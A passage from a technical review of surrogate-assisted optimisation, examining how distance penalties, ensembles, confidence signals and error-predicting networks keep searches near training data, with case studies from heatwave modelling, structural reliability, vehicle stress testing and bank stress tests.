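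Along with the penalty, the final version added random starting layouts, a bonus for covering empty areas and stricter handling of walls. The supplement attributes the smaller gap to the penalty, while the main text attributes it to all of these changes together, and no experiment isolates their individual effects.

The penalty also had a drawback, because it kept each search close to its starting layout. Many of these layouts came from the genetic algorithm, which had explored some parts of the garage much more than others. Several searches stayed near the right-hand wall and left a blind spot in the middle. Wang and colleagues therefore started 5 of the 20 searches from random layouts, which cut the blind area from 1.13% to 0.85% of the floor. The coverage bonus reduced it to 0.07%, but no bonus could make the sensors cover a corner that was out of reach from every starting layout. The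 random starts also weaken the guarantee, since staying close to an untested layout does not keep the search close to the data.

The penalty also conflicted with the rule that sensors be at least one metre from any wall. Some of the starting layouts broke this rule, so the penalty pulled sensors back towards the wall until they stuck at exactly one metre. Moving the starting layouts into the permitted area before running the search fixed this. An anchor therefore needs to satisfy the design's other constraints, or the penalty will pull the design towards breaking them.

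The final layout scored 0.8165 in the simulator, slightly below the genetic algorithm's 0.826. So the penalised search avoided false improvements but did not improve on the best layout it already had. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the surrogate needed only 800 evaluations, compared with 11,307 for the genetic algorithm. But those 800 layouts came from the genetic algorithm's run, so the saving applies only to later searches that can reuse the surrogate.

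### Designs that pass through many conditions

Evaluating some designs requires many inputs to the surrogate. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) optimises a shape together with the manoeuvres it will perform. The surrogate must be accurate in the conditions those manoeuvres reach, which change with the design. The method checks only conditions within a set distance of the current best trajectories, and updates those conditions as the shape changes. Requiring accuracy in all conditions would reject good shapes because of situations that never arise.

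Averaging the distances along a trajectory can hide a brief departure from the training data. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) averages the Mahalanobis distance over each simulated accident and warns of this problem. Its training accidents have about 290 time steps each. If 289 steps lie at a distance of 3 and one lies at 30, the average is only 3.1. Limiting the largest distance instead would catch the departure.

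### Checking the chosen design

Recent engineering studies confirm that accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide to accuracy at the optimum. *HFORD* (2026), which designs inductors for high-frequency chips, calls this the "optimization illusion": the surrogate predicts that a design meets its target almost perfectly, but an electromagnetic simulation shows that it doesn't. The predicted and simulated curves can have similar shapes, but with the simulated peak shifted just enough to miss the target.

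One response is to add data where the search goes. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) optimised power modules using a surrogate trained on only 48 designs, because each simulation took 2.9 hours. The optimisers exploited the surrogate's errors at the edges of the design space. Two rounds of simulating the chosen designs and adding them to the training data removed most of the error at the best compromise designs. As in the hydrogen study, correcting false predictions did not produce a better design, at least on ceramic stress, which was no lower than in the best design already in the database.

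Distance can also be used to decide when to run a simulation. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) lets the optimiser search the whole permitted design space, then calculates the Mahalanobis distance of the chosen shape in the surrogate network's internal representation. Depending on how this distance ranks against those of the training shapes, the method either accepts the shape without a simulation or sends it to the full physics solver. A shape sent to the solver passes only if the solver's result roughly matches the surrogate's prediction and confirms an improvement over the original shape.

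A badly chosen distance threshold does less harm when it is used to trigger a simulation than when it is used to penalise designs. If the threshold is too strict, the engineer runs an unnecessary simulation, whereas a strict penalty could rule out the best design without anyone noticing. If it is too loose, a false prediction close to the training data can still go unchecked.

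## Can a penalised search find real extremes that the data do not contain?

A search for extremes is meant to go beyond the recorded examples, but a distance penalty can remove true extremes along with false ones. A penalised search can find true extremes that need only a small, well-chosen change to an ordinary input. Others are so far from the data that any threshold loose enough to include them would also let in false predictions.

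In the earlier example, the true function is $x - x^2/8$, the training inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the model continues upward in a straight line. If the inputs are evenly spread, their standard deviation is 1.15. The table shows what the search returns under a hard bound at four thresholds.

| Threshold ($k$) | Input found | Predicted output | True output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.31 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
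| 3 | 3.46 | 2.23 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 4.62 | 2.81 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 6.93 | 3.96 | 0.93 |

The best recorded output is 1.5 and the true maximum is 2, so the search finds a real improvement at thresholds of 3 and 4. At a threshold of 6, it returns an input that is worse than the best one in the data. The predictions rise all the way down the table, so they do not show where to stop.

### A hotter version of a real heatwave

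Weather suits a penalised search because small changes to the atmosphere grow over several days. An extreme outcome can therefore start from a state very close to one that occurred.

In June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest brought 49.6 °C to Lytton in Canada, 4.6 °C above the country's previous record. Whittaker and Di Luca (2026), in *Constructing extreme heatwave storylines with differentiable climate models*, searched for a worse version of it. They used NeuralGCM, a climate model that solves the equations of atmospheric motion numerically and uses a neural network for the remaining physical processes. The search starts from the recorded state of the atmosphere on 21 June, eight days before the peak, and adjusts that state by gradient descent to minimise

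$$\beta\,\frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{\bar T} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\frac{(\Delta x_i)^2}{x_{\text{ref},i}^2}$$

Here $\bar T$ is the region's average near-ground temperature over the last five days of an 11-day simulation, and $T_{\text{ref}}$ is a typical temperature, so the first term falls as the heatwave gets hotter. The second term is a quadratic distance penalty on the change $\Delta x_i$ to each of seven fields: temperature, surface pressure, humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, and two that describe the wind.

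For comparison, Whittaker and Di Luca ran an ensemble of 75 simulations of the same event with random disturbances. Searches of 50 and 75 steps both produced hotter weather than any ensemble member, with peaks of 37.0 °C and 38.9 °C. They measured a heatwave's intensity as its average excess over the 99th percentile of daily temperature. By this measure, the search produced a heatwave up to 3.7 °C more intense than the most extreme ensemble member's.

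Beating the ensemble is weak evidence, however, because NeuralGCM underestimates the real peak by about 6 °C when started eight days ahead. In the historical record that supplied the starting state, the region reached nearly 40 °C, slightly hotter than the search's result. So the search found roughly the peak that really occurred, which random sampling of the same model had missed. This is encouraging, although the search may have reached that temperature by offsetting the model's cold bias. Real temperatures fell after 29 June, but those in the search's heatwave stayed high until 1 July, because the loss rewards five hot days instead of one. Nothing in the historical record confirms those extra hot days.

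The 50-step search supposedly used a third less compute than the ensemble, but this figure counts each search step as one simulation. Each step also calculates a gradient back through the whole simulation, so the real saving is smaller.

### How far did the heatwave search move?

The table compares the largest change that each search made anywhere in the atmosphere with the largest disturbance in the ensemble.

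| Field | 50 steps | 75 steps | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (K) | 4.83 | 4.99 | 7.60 |
| East–west wind (m/s) | 8.37 | 5.59 | 12.70 |
| North–south wind (m/s) | 4.77 | 4.12 | 7.94 |
| Specific humidity | 0.0023 | 0.0011 | 0.0032 |
| Cloud ice (mg/kg) | 7.6 | 5.2 | 43.5 |
| Cloud water (mg/kg) | 15.0 | 24.2 | 76.1 |
| Surface pressure (Pa) | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |

Every change is within the ensemble's range except surface pressure, which the ensemble does not disturb. But this comparison checks each field separately, so, like a box-shaped trust region, it can't show whether the combination of changes is plausible. The search chose one coordinated pattern across the whole globe, while the ensemble's disturbances were random. The pattern was at least smooth, with most of its energy at large scales, whereas the energy of pure noise would have been spread evenly over all scales.

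The penalty measures distance from one observed state rather than from the training mean, as is usual. This suits the question of how much worse this particular event could have been. It also makes the penalty zero at a real weather pattern, whereas an average of many days' weather might not resemble any real day.

The other difference is that the penalty divides each change by the field's absolute mean on the starting day rather than by a standard deviation. If the air averages 250 K, a change of 5 K counts as 2%, whether temperatures at that place usually vary by 1 K or by 20 K. The penalty also depends on the units. The same air averages −23 °C, so using Celsius would multiply the temperature penalty by about 118, whereas a standard deviation is the same in both units.

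The weights $\lambda_i$ could correct for this, but Whittaker and Di Luca chose them by trial and error. They state that a longer search needs heavier penalties because it gives the changes more time to grow. But their 75-step run has half the penalty weights of their 50-step run, and half the weight $\beta$ on temperature. Halving all the weights does not move the minimum of the loss. Since the two runs gave different peaks, at least one had not reached that minimum. The number of steps therefore affected how extreme the heatwave became, and the penalty was not the only limit on distance.

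Whittaker and Di Luca call for running the altered starting states in a conventional weather model, such as the one used by Environment and Climate Change Canada, to test whether the extra heat depends on errors specific to NeuralGCM. Their paper doesn't include that test. They did repeat the search at twice the resolution, and the result again exceeded the whole ensemble, but the two versions of NeuralGCM share a design and may share its errors. A conventional model would also include the effect of dry soil, which NeuralGCM leaves out. Dry soil tends to intensify heatwaves, so they think their estimate is probably too low.

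### Finding the heatwave that happened

Vonich and Hakim (2024) ran a related search on the same event in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*. They used GraphCast, a purely learned weather model whose training data ended in 2015. GraphCast's ten-day forecast from the recorded state on 20 June missed the heatwave. They then adjusted the starting state to minimise the squared difference between the forecast and the weather that followed.

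After at most 100 steps, the forecast error over the region at day ten had fallen by about 90%. A version that minimised the error over the whole globe reduced the regional error by about 85%. It changed the temperature by at most 0.81 K at any atmospheric level above the ground, with a median change of 0.05 K, and the horizontal wind by at most 0.77 m/s. Vonich and Hakim consider changes of this size comparable to the errors in the observed state.

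These changes were much smaller than those in the heatwave search, even though the loss had no distance penalty. One likely reason is that the search had a target to stop at. The real starting state was also presumably close to the recorded one, so a good answer was nearby.

To test whether the search had merely exploited GraphCast's errors, Vonich and Hakim gave the altered state to Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different architecture. It also forecast the heatwave, though with temperatures 3 to 5 °C too low in some areas. The forecast stayed similar when they removed all the fine detail from the changes, keeping less than 1% of the numbers that described them. The improvement therefore came from broad weather patterns rather than precisely arranged tiny adjustments. But both are learned models, which typically train on the same historical weather record, so they could share some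 errors.

This is good evidence that a real extreme missing from the training data can lie very close to an observed input. It is weaker evidence that an extremal search would find such an extreme, because Vonich and Hakim already knew what weather to aim for. Other changes of the same size might make the model predict heatwaves that the real atmosphere would never produce.

### The background term in weather forecasting

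Weather centres have long used a distance penalty for a different purpose. Before each forecast, they must estimate the current state of the atmosphere from observations that are far too sparse to determine it. This is called data assimilation, and a common method chooses the state $x$ that minimises

$$(x-x_b)^\top B^{-1}(x-x_b) + \big(y-H(x)\big)^\top R^{-1}\big(y-H(x)\big)$$

The background $x_b$ is the latest short-range forecast, and $B$ is the covariance of its errors. The observations are $y$, the function $H$ calculates what the instruments would record if the state were $x$, and $R$ is the covariance of the observation errors. The first part, the background term, is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the forecast. In the version called 4D-Var, $H$ also runs the weather model forward, so observations from several hours can correct the starting state.

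The heatwave search has the same structure, with an objective that rewards heat in place of the observations. Whittaker and Di Luca describe it as closely related to a 2019 study by Plotkin and colleagues, who adapted 4D-Var to intensify past tropical cyclones with as little change as possible. The heatwave search mainly lacks $B$, the full error covariance, which allows larger changes where the forecast is uncertain and penalises combinations that the atmosphere rarely produces, such as winds that don't match the pressure pattern. The heatwave penalty has one scale and one weight for each field and doesn't account for how the fields vary together.

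The background term can also suppress real extremes. Suppose the background temperature is 20 °C, a thermometer reads 30 °C, and both have a typical error of 1 °C. The best estimate is then 25 °C, even if the thermometer is right. In practice, many systems discard an observation this far from the background, which removes faulty readings but can also remove a true reading of an event the forecast missed.

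### The nearest failure

Structural engineers turn the problem around. Instead of fixing a distance and looking for the worst outcome, they define failure and look for the closest input that causes it. Broccardo and Royset, in *Beyond the Design Point*, describe the standard method, which Hasofer and Lind introduced in 1974. It first converts the uncertain quantities, such as loads and material strengths, into independent standard normal variables $z$. If failure occurs when $G(z) \le 0$, the method finds

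$$\beta = \min_z \lVert z\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad G(z) = 0$$

The distance $\beta$ is the reliability index, and the closest point is the design point. If the boundary of the failure region is flat, the probability of failure is exactly $\Phi(-\beta)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the boundary is curved, $\Phi(-\beta)$ is an approximation. In one worked example, *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) finds an index of 2.74, which implies a failure probability of 0.00307. A simulation with ten million samples gives 0.00287.

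This form of the search needs neither a threshold nor a penalty weight. An engineer using a surrogate could likewise choose a target output, find the nearest input predicted to reach it, and report the distance. If the best prediction rises steadily as the distance limit increases, both forms of the search find the same inputs.

The index also clarifies what distance means in many dimensions. With 100 variables, almost all samples lie more than 3 from the mean, yet a system with a flat failure boundary at distance 3 fails only about once in 740 trials. A typical failure lies about 10.5 from the mean. It is extreme in the direction that causes failure and ordinary in the other 99. The design point is average in those 99 directions, so it identifies the direction that causes failure but doesn't resemble any failure that would actually occur.

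For the same reason, the region around the design point becomes less important as the number of variables grows. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) notes that this region often accounts for much of the failure probability when there are few variables. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) says it may not do so in very high dimensions.

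A search can also miss the nearest failure. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) considers a system that fails if one variable exceeds 5 or another falls below −4. It tests a method that moves samples towards failure in stages. The function $G$ can be written in several ways that give the same failure boundary. With one of them, all the samples moved to the failure at distance 5 because $G$ sloped that way near the mean, and the estimated failure probability was about 100 times too low. Starting searches from several places reduces this risk.

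Broccardo and Royset raise a different objection, that the design point lies where failure begins and so doesn't show how severe failures can get. They construct two structures with different load distributions, each with a failure probability of 0.000245. Both have the same index, but one can fail much more severely than the other. An engineer looking for the worst case therefore needs to search at several levels of severity, not just where failure begins.

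### Likely failures of aircraft and cars

Some failures come from a sequence of events, such as the movements of a pedestrian in front of a car. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. They argue that likelihood matters because failure is almost always possible. An oncoming driver can swerve into any self-driving car at the last moment, but such a crash reveals little about how well the car drives.

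Lee and colleagues' adversarial search uses reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the behaviour of other vehicles. At each step the reward is $\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability density of the chosen disturbance. If the simulation ends without a failure, the method subtracts a measure of how far the simulation was from failing. For normally distributed disturbances, the log density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the method in effect looks for the failure with the smallest total squared distance. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and reported the near-collisions it found to the developers.

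Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. In place of the log density, they used a reward of

$$-\log(1+M)$$

at each step, where $M$ is the disturbance's Mahalanobis distance from the expected behaviour. This levels off for large disturbances, with the weakness that the earlier section described for such penalties. One violent movement at distance 10 costs 2.4, while ten mild movements at distance 1 cost 6.9, so the search prefers the violent one. Under the normal distribution that defines $M$, the violent movement's density is more than $10^{19}$ times lower.

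The same reward penalises tiny disturbances too heavily. At a distance of 0.1 the penalty is 0.095, although the log density falls by only 0.005. This probably affected the results, because one of the two search algorithms couldn't reduce the sensor noise to exactly zero. In the first scenario, that slight noise accounted for 60 of that algorithm's total penalty of 131.

The search found collisions in all three scenarios, but only one was informative. In that one, the pedestrian walked almost normally into the car's path, and the car reacted too late because it ignored people until they were in the road. In the other two, the pedestrian turned towards the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for these two and conclude that such collisions do not show how to improve the car. They suggest counting only collisions that are the car's fault. A distance penalty cannot make this distinction,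 since a likely event can still be useless to the designer.

The original method also stops rewarding severity once a failure occurs. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward to count both the failure's severity and its likelihood. As in an extremal search, the user must then decide how much likelihood to give up for a worse outcome.

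### Stress tests for banks

Bank regulators require stress tests that are both severe and plausible. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) meets both requirements by searching for the economic scenario with the lowest expected profit within a Mahalanobis distance $k$ of the expected scenario. Its example is a set of loans worth €1 million to 100 borrowers. The scenarios have four variables: economic output, domestic and foreign interest rates, and the euro–Swiss franc exchange rate.

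The first test used a scenario that a bank might choose by hand, a 3% fall in economic output, which lies at a distance of 5.42. For loans in Swiss francs to the safer group of borrowers, expected profit fell only from €15,999 to €15,870. In the worst scenario at the same distance, the bank had an expected loss of €95,591, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulations required it to hold. The search could therefore find a danger that the hand-picked scenario had missed, even with a limit on distance.

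The result depended heavily on the threshold, as the table for the same loans shows. The exchange rate is in francs per euro.

| Threshold ($k$) | Change in exchange rate (standard deviations) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.00 | €14,855 |
| 4 | +4.00 | €13,859 |
| 6 | −5.74 | −€135,203 |

At thresholds of 2 and 4, the worst case is a weaker franc, which slightly reduces the value of the bank's interest margin. At 6, it is a much stronger franc, which raises the borrowers' debts in euros until many of them default. A bank that stopped at 4 would have seen only a mild risk and protected itself against a weaker franc instead of a stronger one. In the worst case at 6, a euro buys 1.19 francs. The euro did fall below that level in 2011, though over a longer period than the one year the study modelled.

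Searching at several thresholds reveals such a jump but can't show whether the more distant scenario is plausible. The simulated economic data were not normally distributed, so a distance of 6 cannot be reliably converted to a probability.

Breuer and colleagues also show how to fill in the variables that a scenario leaves open. The most plausible choice is their expected value given the variables that the scenario fixes. For example, suppose two standard normal variables have a correlation of 0.9, and a scenario sets one of them to 2. If the other is at its expected value of 1.8, the scenario lies at a distance of 2. If the other stays at its overall average of 0, the distance is 4.59. Changing one input while holding the rest at their averages can therefore create a much less plausible scenario than intended.

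### Irrelevant variables can inflate the worst case

Earlier stress tests often set the limit by probability, for example by searching the ellipsoid that contains 95% of scenarios. Suppose that a loss depends linearly on two independent standard normal variables:

$$\text{loss} = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2$$

The circle that contains 95% of scenarios has a radius of 2.45, so the worst loss inside it is $2.45\,\lVert w\rVert$. If we add eight variables that have no effect on the loss, the region that contains 95% of scenarios is ten-dimensional and has a radius of 4.28. In the worst case, the irrelevant variables are zero and the whole distance is in the first two, so the worst loss rises by 75% to $4.28\,\lVert w\rVert$, although the bank's risk is the same.

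The probability of a loss worse than the reported worst case also changes from about one in 140 to about one in 107,000. The 95% figure is only the share of scenarios inside the region.

Breuer and colleagues give a more realistic example in which two risk managers examine the same bonds. One describes interest rates with 150 variables and the other with 310. Both use a 95% region, and the second manager's worst loss is 1.4 times the first's. *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss* recommends fixing the Mahalanobis radius instead, because irrelevant variables then have no effect on the worst loss.

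The earlier advice was to raise the threshold with the number of dimensions, because a fixed radius of 2.45 contains 95% of the data in two dimensions but only 18% in ten. That advice applies to a stress test, which calculates losses with a formula treated as valid everywhere, so distance only has to measure how plausible a scenario is. The same is true of most structural reliability problems and of the simulated car. The advice differs for a learned model because the threshold must also keep the search where the model has training examples.

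The threshold could be chosen from the rarity of the extreme if plausibility were the only concern. For a linear output and normally distributed inputs, the nearest input that produces a once-in-a-thousand outcome is at a distance of 3.09 from the mean, and the nearest that produces a once-in-a-million outcome is at 4.75, regardless of the number of dimensions. But in 100 dimensions, both distances fall in the nearly empty region around the mean, where the model has few training examples.

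One threshold on distance from the mean therefore can't serve both purposes in high dimensions. Dropping inputs that don't affect the output brings the thresholds needed for the two purposes closer together. The search can also start from a real example, as the heatwave search did, and limit both how rare the final combination of inputs may be in the direction that raises the output and how far it may be from the nearest training examples.

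## When does staying near the data keep predictions accurate?

A model's prediction for an input near a training example is accurate if the model fits that example well and its error changes slowly as the input changes. These conditions give a simple bound on the error, but the bound is too loose to be useful for most surrogates. Researchers have therefore also measured how error grows with distance and built methods intended to detect the error directly.

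### A bound on the error

Suppose that an input $x$ lies at distance $s$ from a training input, and that the model's error at that training input is at most $e$. Suppose also that the model's output changes by at most $L_1$ per unit of distance and the true function's output by at most $L_2$. These limits are known as Lipschitz constants. Between the training input and $x$, the model's output can move by $L_1s$ and the true output by $L_2s$, and in the worst case they move in opposite directions. So

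$$|\hat f(x) - f(x)| \le e + (L_1+L_2)\,s$$

With $e = 0.1$ and $L_1 + L_2 = 5$, the error is at most 0.2 at $s = 0.02$ and at most 5.1 at $s = 1$. If the output has a standard deviation of 1 over the training data, the bound of 0.2 is useful, but the bound of 5.1 rules out almost nothing.

The bound also shows how heavy a penalty must be to guarantee a result. Let $s(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input. Then the penalised score

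$$\hat f(x) - (L_1+L_2)\,s(x) - e$$

is never higher than the true output, so whatever design the search returns is at least as good as its score. Unfortunately, this search never leaves the training data. Moving away from an example raises the prediction by at most $L_1$ per unit of distance but raises the penalty by $L_1 + L_2$, so the best score is always at a training example.

An engineer needs a limit on how fast the error itself changes, $L_e$, to justify leaving the data. This limit is never more than $L_1 + L_2$, and it is much smaller if the model follows the true function closely. In the earlier example, the true function is $x - x^2/8$, the data end at $x = 2$ and the model continues with a slope of 0.5. Between 2 and 3, both functions have slopes of up to 0.5, so $L_1 + L_2 = 1$, and a penalty with that weight keeps the search at 2. But the error is $(x-2)^2/8$, which changes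 by at most 0.25 per unit. A penalty with a weight of 0.25 lets the search move to 3, where the output is guaranteed to be at least 1.75, compared with the best recorded output of 1.5. The true output at 3 is 1.875.

Calculating $L_e$ here required knowing the true function beyond the data. In practice, engineers have to estimate $L_e$ or derive it from the physics. If the true function can jump, as when a beam suddenly buckles, $L_e$ has no finite value.

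### Covering the space takes too many examples

The bound depends on the distance to the nearest training input, which a limit on distance from the mean does not control. In the earlier example of 1,000 training inputs in 100 dimensions, a typical new input would pass the 99% limit on distance from the mean, but it lay about 11 from the nearest training input. With the constants above, the bound on its error is about 55.

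A network may still predict such inputs well. Many networks are accurate on held-out test inputs, which lie just as far from the training data. Their accuracy comes from having learned a pattern that the true function also follows, not from closeness to a training example. The bound ignores such patterns because it allows for the worst possible function in every gap between training examples.

Collecting more data shrinks the gaps very slowly. Suppose each input variable runs from 0 to 1, and every possible input must have an example within 0.1 of it in each variable. Each example covers an interval of width 0.2 in each variable, so covering every input takes at least $5^d$ examples for $d$ variables. That is 125 examples for three variables, about 10 million for ten, and about $4 \times 10^{26}$ for the 38 variables of the wing search. Halving the allowed distance multiplies the number of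 examples needed by $2^d$.

If the data vary mainly in a few directions and the search stays close to them, prediction accuracy depends on the number of those directions rather than the total number of input dimensions.

### Smoothed distance to the nearest example

Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, use distance to the nearest example to plan a robot's movements. A learned model predicts how the robot's state will respond to each action, and the search chooses a sequence of actions. Distance to the nearest example has kinks where one example takes over from another as the nearest, so they smooth it:

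$$d_\sigma(x)^2 = -\sigma^2 \ln \sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)} + C$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the amount of smoothing and $C$ is a constant that keeps the result positive. Apart from this constant, the expression approaches half the squared distance to the nearest example as $\sigma$ shrinks. Suh and colleagues prove that a gradient search that minimises this distance alone, while $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, almost always ends at a training example. They also adapt the error bound to the smoothed distance:

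$$|\hat f(x) - f(x)| \le e + \sqrt{2}\,L_e\sqrt{d_\sigma(x)^2 + \sigma^2\ln N - C}$$

where $e$ is now the error at the nearest example and $N$ is the number of examples. Smoothing loosens the bound. With 1,000 examples and $\sigma = 0.1$, it adds $0.37L_e$ even at a training example, if the other examples are far away.

They suggest estimating $L_e$ from pairs of examples, by dividing the difference between their errors by the distance between them. This estimate can be far too low. If the model fits every training example perfectly, all these ratios are zero, however wrong the model is between those examples. Held-out examples make the estimate more realistic, but it can still miss a steep rise in error between them.

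Calculating the smoothed distance requires a pass through the whole data set at every step, so Suh and colleagues train a second network to estimate its gradient. They add random noise to examples and train the network to predict the direction back towards the originals. They train it on the gradient because an accurate approximation of a function can still have the wrong gradient. For example, adding $0.01\cos(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. The exact guarantees no longer hold once a network estimates the gradient.

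In one test, the search had to plan 15 control images, each 32 by 32 pixels, to move a dot to a target. The table compares the cost predicted for each plan with the actual cost when the plan was carried out. An ensemble penalty, discussed below, penalises disagreement between several models.

| Method | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty, gradient search | 88 | 125 |
| No penalty, gradient search | 0.8 | 1,862 |
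| Ensemble penalty, gradient search | 4,032 | 1,380 |
| Ensemble penalty, search by random sampling | 2,245 | 2,902 |

Without a distance penalty, the search found unrealistic images that exploited the way the cost was calculated, and the actual cost was more than 2,000 times the predicted one. The penalty reduced the actual cost by 93%, though it was still 42% higher than predicted. These results come from a single problem, with no measure of how much they would vary.

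On seven of the nine tasks in a standard simulated robot-control benchmark, the distance-penalised planner scored higher than a method with an ensemble penalty. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Planning with a distance penalty can also do worse than imitating the recorded actions. On one walking task, imitation scored 75 and the planner scored 36.

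### Measured error against distance

Seidel, Abouzahr and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Inverse Design of Transmon Qubits Using Neural Networks*, directly measured how a surrogate model's error grows with distance from its training data. Their surrogate models a superconducting qubit, a basic component of some quantum computers. It uses three measurements of the qubit's layout to predict the frequency of the qubit's first energy transition and its anharmonicity, the difference between the frequencies of its first two transitions.

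The training set contained 1,353 simulated layouts. Seidel and colleagues generated 50,000 random layouts inside its convex hull, scaled each measurement from 0 to 1, and found the distance from each random layout to the nearest training layout. They divided the range of distances into ten equal bands and ran a full electromagnetic simulation of ten layouts from each. Most random layouts were close to the data, so without the bands almost all the simulations would have tested short distances.

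Errors grew with distance, but the error in frequency stayed within a few per cent over the whole range. The error in anharmonicity grew about twice as fast, as expected, because anharmonicity is inversely proportional to the circuit's capacitance while frequency varies roughly with the inverse of its square root. Copying the properties of the nearest training layout worked about as well as the network at short distances, but its accuracy fell faster as distance grew. The network had therefore learned something about the relation between layout and properties that held between the training layouts.

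This was an easy case for a surrogate because it had only three inputs, both outputs depended on a single capacitance, and every test layout was inside the hull. The layouts were also random, so the optimizer's curse did not apply. The error could be much larger at an input that a search selects.

In the same study, Seidel and colleagues trained a second network to propose layouts with requested capacitances, using a surrogate to evaluate its proposals. The capacitances predicted by the surrogate differed from the requested ones by a median of 0.31%. In full simulations of 50 of the layouts, the median difference was 2.7%, almost nine times as large.

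More data of the same kind would probably not help much. Training on the full set instead of half of it reduced the error in frequency only from 0.16% to 0.13%. Seidel and colleagues conclude that the remaining error depends more on where the examples are than on how many there are, and recommend running new simulations in the sparse regions.

### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task, usually from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere, so the search can penalise disagreement by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of their predictions. One advantage over a distance penalty is that the search can still go beyond the data if all the models have learned the same correct pattern, because their predictions agree there too. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their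 method discourages such extrapolation by design.

But models with the same architecture can also agree on a wrong answer. In the running example, suppose the models' predictions all continue in straight lines beyond $x = 2$, with slopes that average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.05. At $x = 10$ their average prediction is 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, while the true value is −2.5, so the error is 20 times the disagreement. The average prediction rises by 0.5 per unit and the disagreement by only 0.05, so the penalty can't stop the search unless its weight is above 10.

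Disagreement can also vanish by coincidence. Two models' predictions may cross at a point even though they differ widely on either side of it, and a gradient search that minimises disagreement can get stuck there. Suh and colleagues think this happened when they used six networks to plan how to swing up a pole on a cart. A slower search based on random sampling eventually found better plans than a gradient search, probably because the randomness let it escape such points. Their image-planning results fit this explanation, since the gradient search with an ensemble penalty failed to find a plan that scored well even on the model's own predictions. In the virus experiment described earlier, disagreement also tracked the surrogate's errors poorly.

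### A learned confidence signal

Some surrogates estimate their own reliability. NeuralFoil, a network that predicts the forces on a wing section, outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 with each prediction. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* constrains its glider design so that this confidence is at least 0.6 in the flight conditions that the glider's manoeuvres reach.

For a short landing, removing the constraint lowered the predicted objective, which the search minimises, from 192 to 160, but NeuralFoil's confidence fell almost to zero. The search produced a very thick wing section whose upper surface crossed its lower one. XFoil, the simulator that generated NeuralFoil's training data, gave no answer for 92% of the conditions near the flight path. In the remaining conditions, NeuralFoil's median error was 13%. With the constraint, confidence stayed at 0.97 and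 the median error was 3.5%.

A confidence signal can account for more than distance, but it is learned too and can be wrong in unfamiliar regions. The search is pushed towards such mistakes, because falsely high confidence lets it keep a falsely good prediction. It did not exploit them in this test, but the test covered only one task. The results were also checked against the simulator that the network imitates, so they do not show how accurately either predicts a real glider's flight.

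### A second network that predicts the error

In their gas turbine and refinery study, Ansar and colleagues add a check after the search has finished. They train a network to predict a plant's output, then a second network to predict the first one's error from the same inputs. If the predicted error at the chosen operating point is above a fixed threshold, set on validation data, they label the point as weakly modelled.

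The check worked well for the refinery's fuel oil output, identifying 10 of the 11 test points with large errors and raising 2 false alarms. For the turbine's heat rate, it identified only 12 of 22 and raised 8 false alarms. The plant records contain sensor noise and changing operating conditions, which make the error harder to predict.

Ansar and colleagues then searched for the best refinery settings under each of seven limits on carbon dioxide emissions, and once with no added limit. All eight solutions satisfied the limit on Mahalanobis distance, but the second network labelled all eight as weakly modelled. Their predicted errors ranged from 13.1 to 101.5 grams per second, all above the threshold of 11.9.

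The solutions may still have been good, because fuel oil flows at about 44 kilograms per second and even the largest predicted error is only 0.23% of that. The threshold marks errors that are large for this very accurate surrogate, but they may be too small to matter to the plant. Ansar and colleagues suggest using an engineering limit instead where one exists. The turbine results are more worrying, because the largest predicted error was about 5% of the heat rate. Ansar and colleagues did not rerun the simulator or the plant at any of the solutions, so nobody knows how many of the labels were right.

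Adding the predicted error back to the original prediction can make the prediction better or worse. On test data, this correction reduced the typical error for fuel oil from 10.3 to 4.7 grams per second. For carbon dioxide, it reduced the error on validation data but increased it on test data, from 0.78 to 2.55 kilograms per hour.

The second network learns from the same inputs as the first, so it has no more information about the gaps between them. If the first network memorises its training examples, its errors on them are close to zero, and the second network learns to predict zero everywhere. Ansar and colleagues keep the second network out of the search, which at least prevents the search from looking for inputs where that network fails to predict an error.

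### Conservative objective models

The methods above restrict the search or check its result without changing the surrogate. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* instead trains the surrogate to give low values at unfamiliar inputs, with the aim that predictions there fall below the true values. A search on this model is then less likely to move away from the training data.

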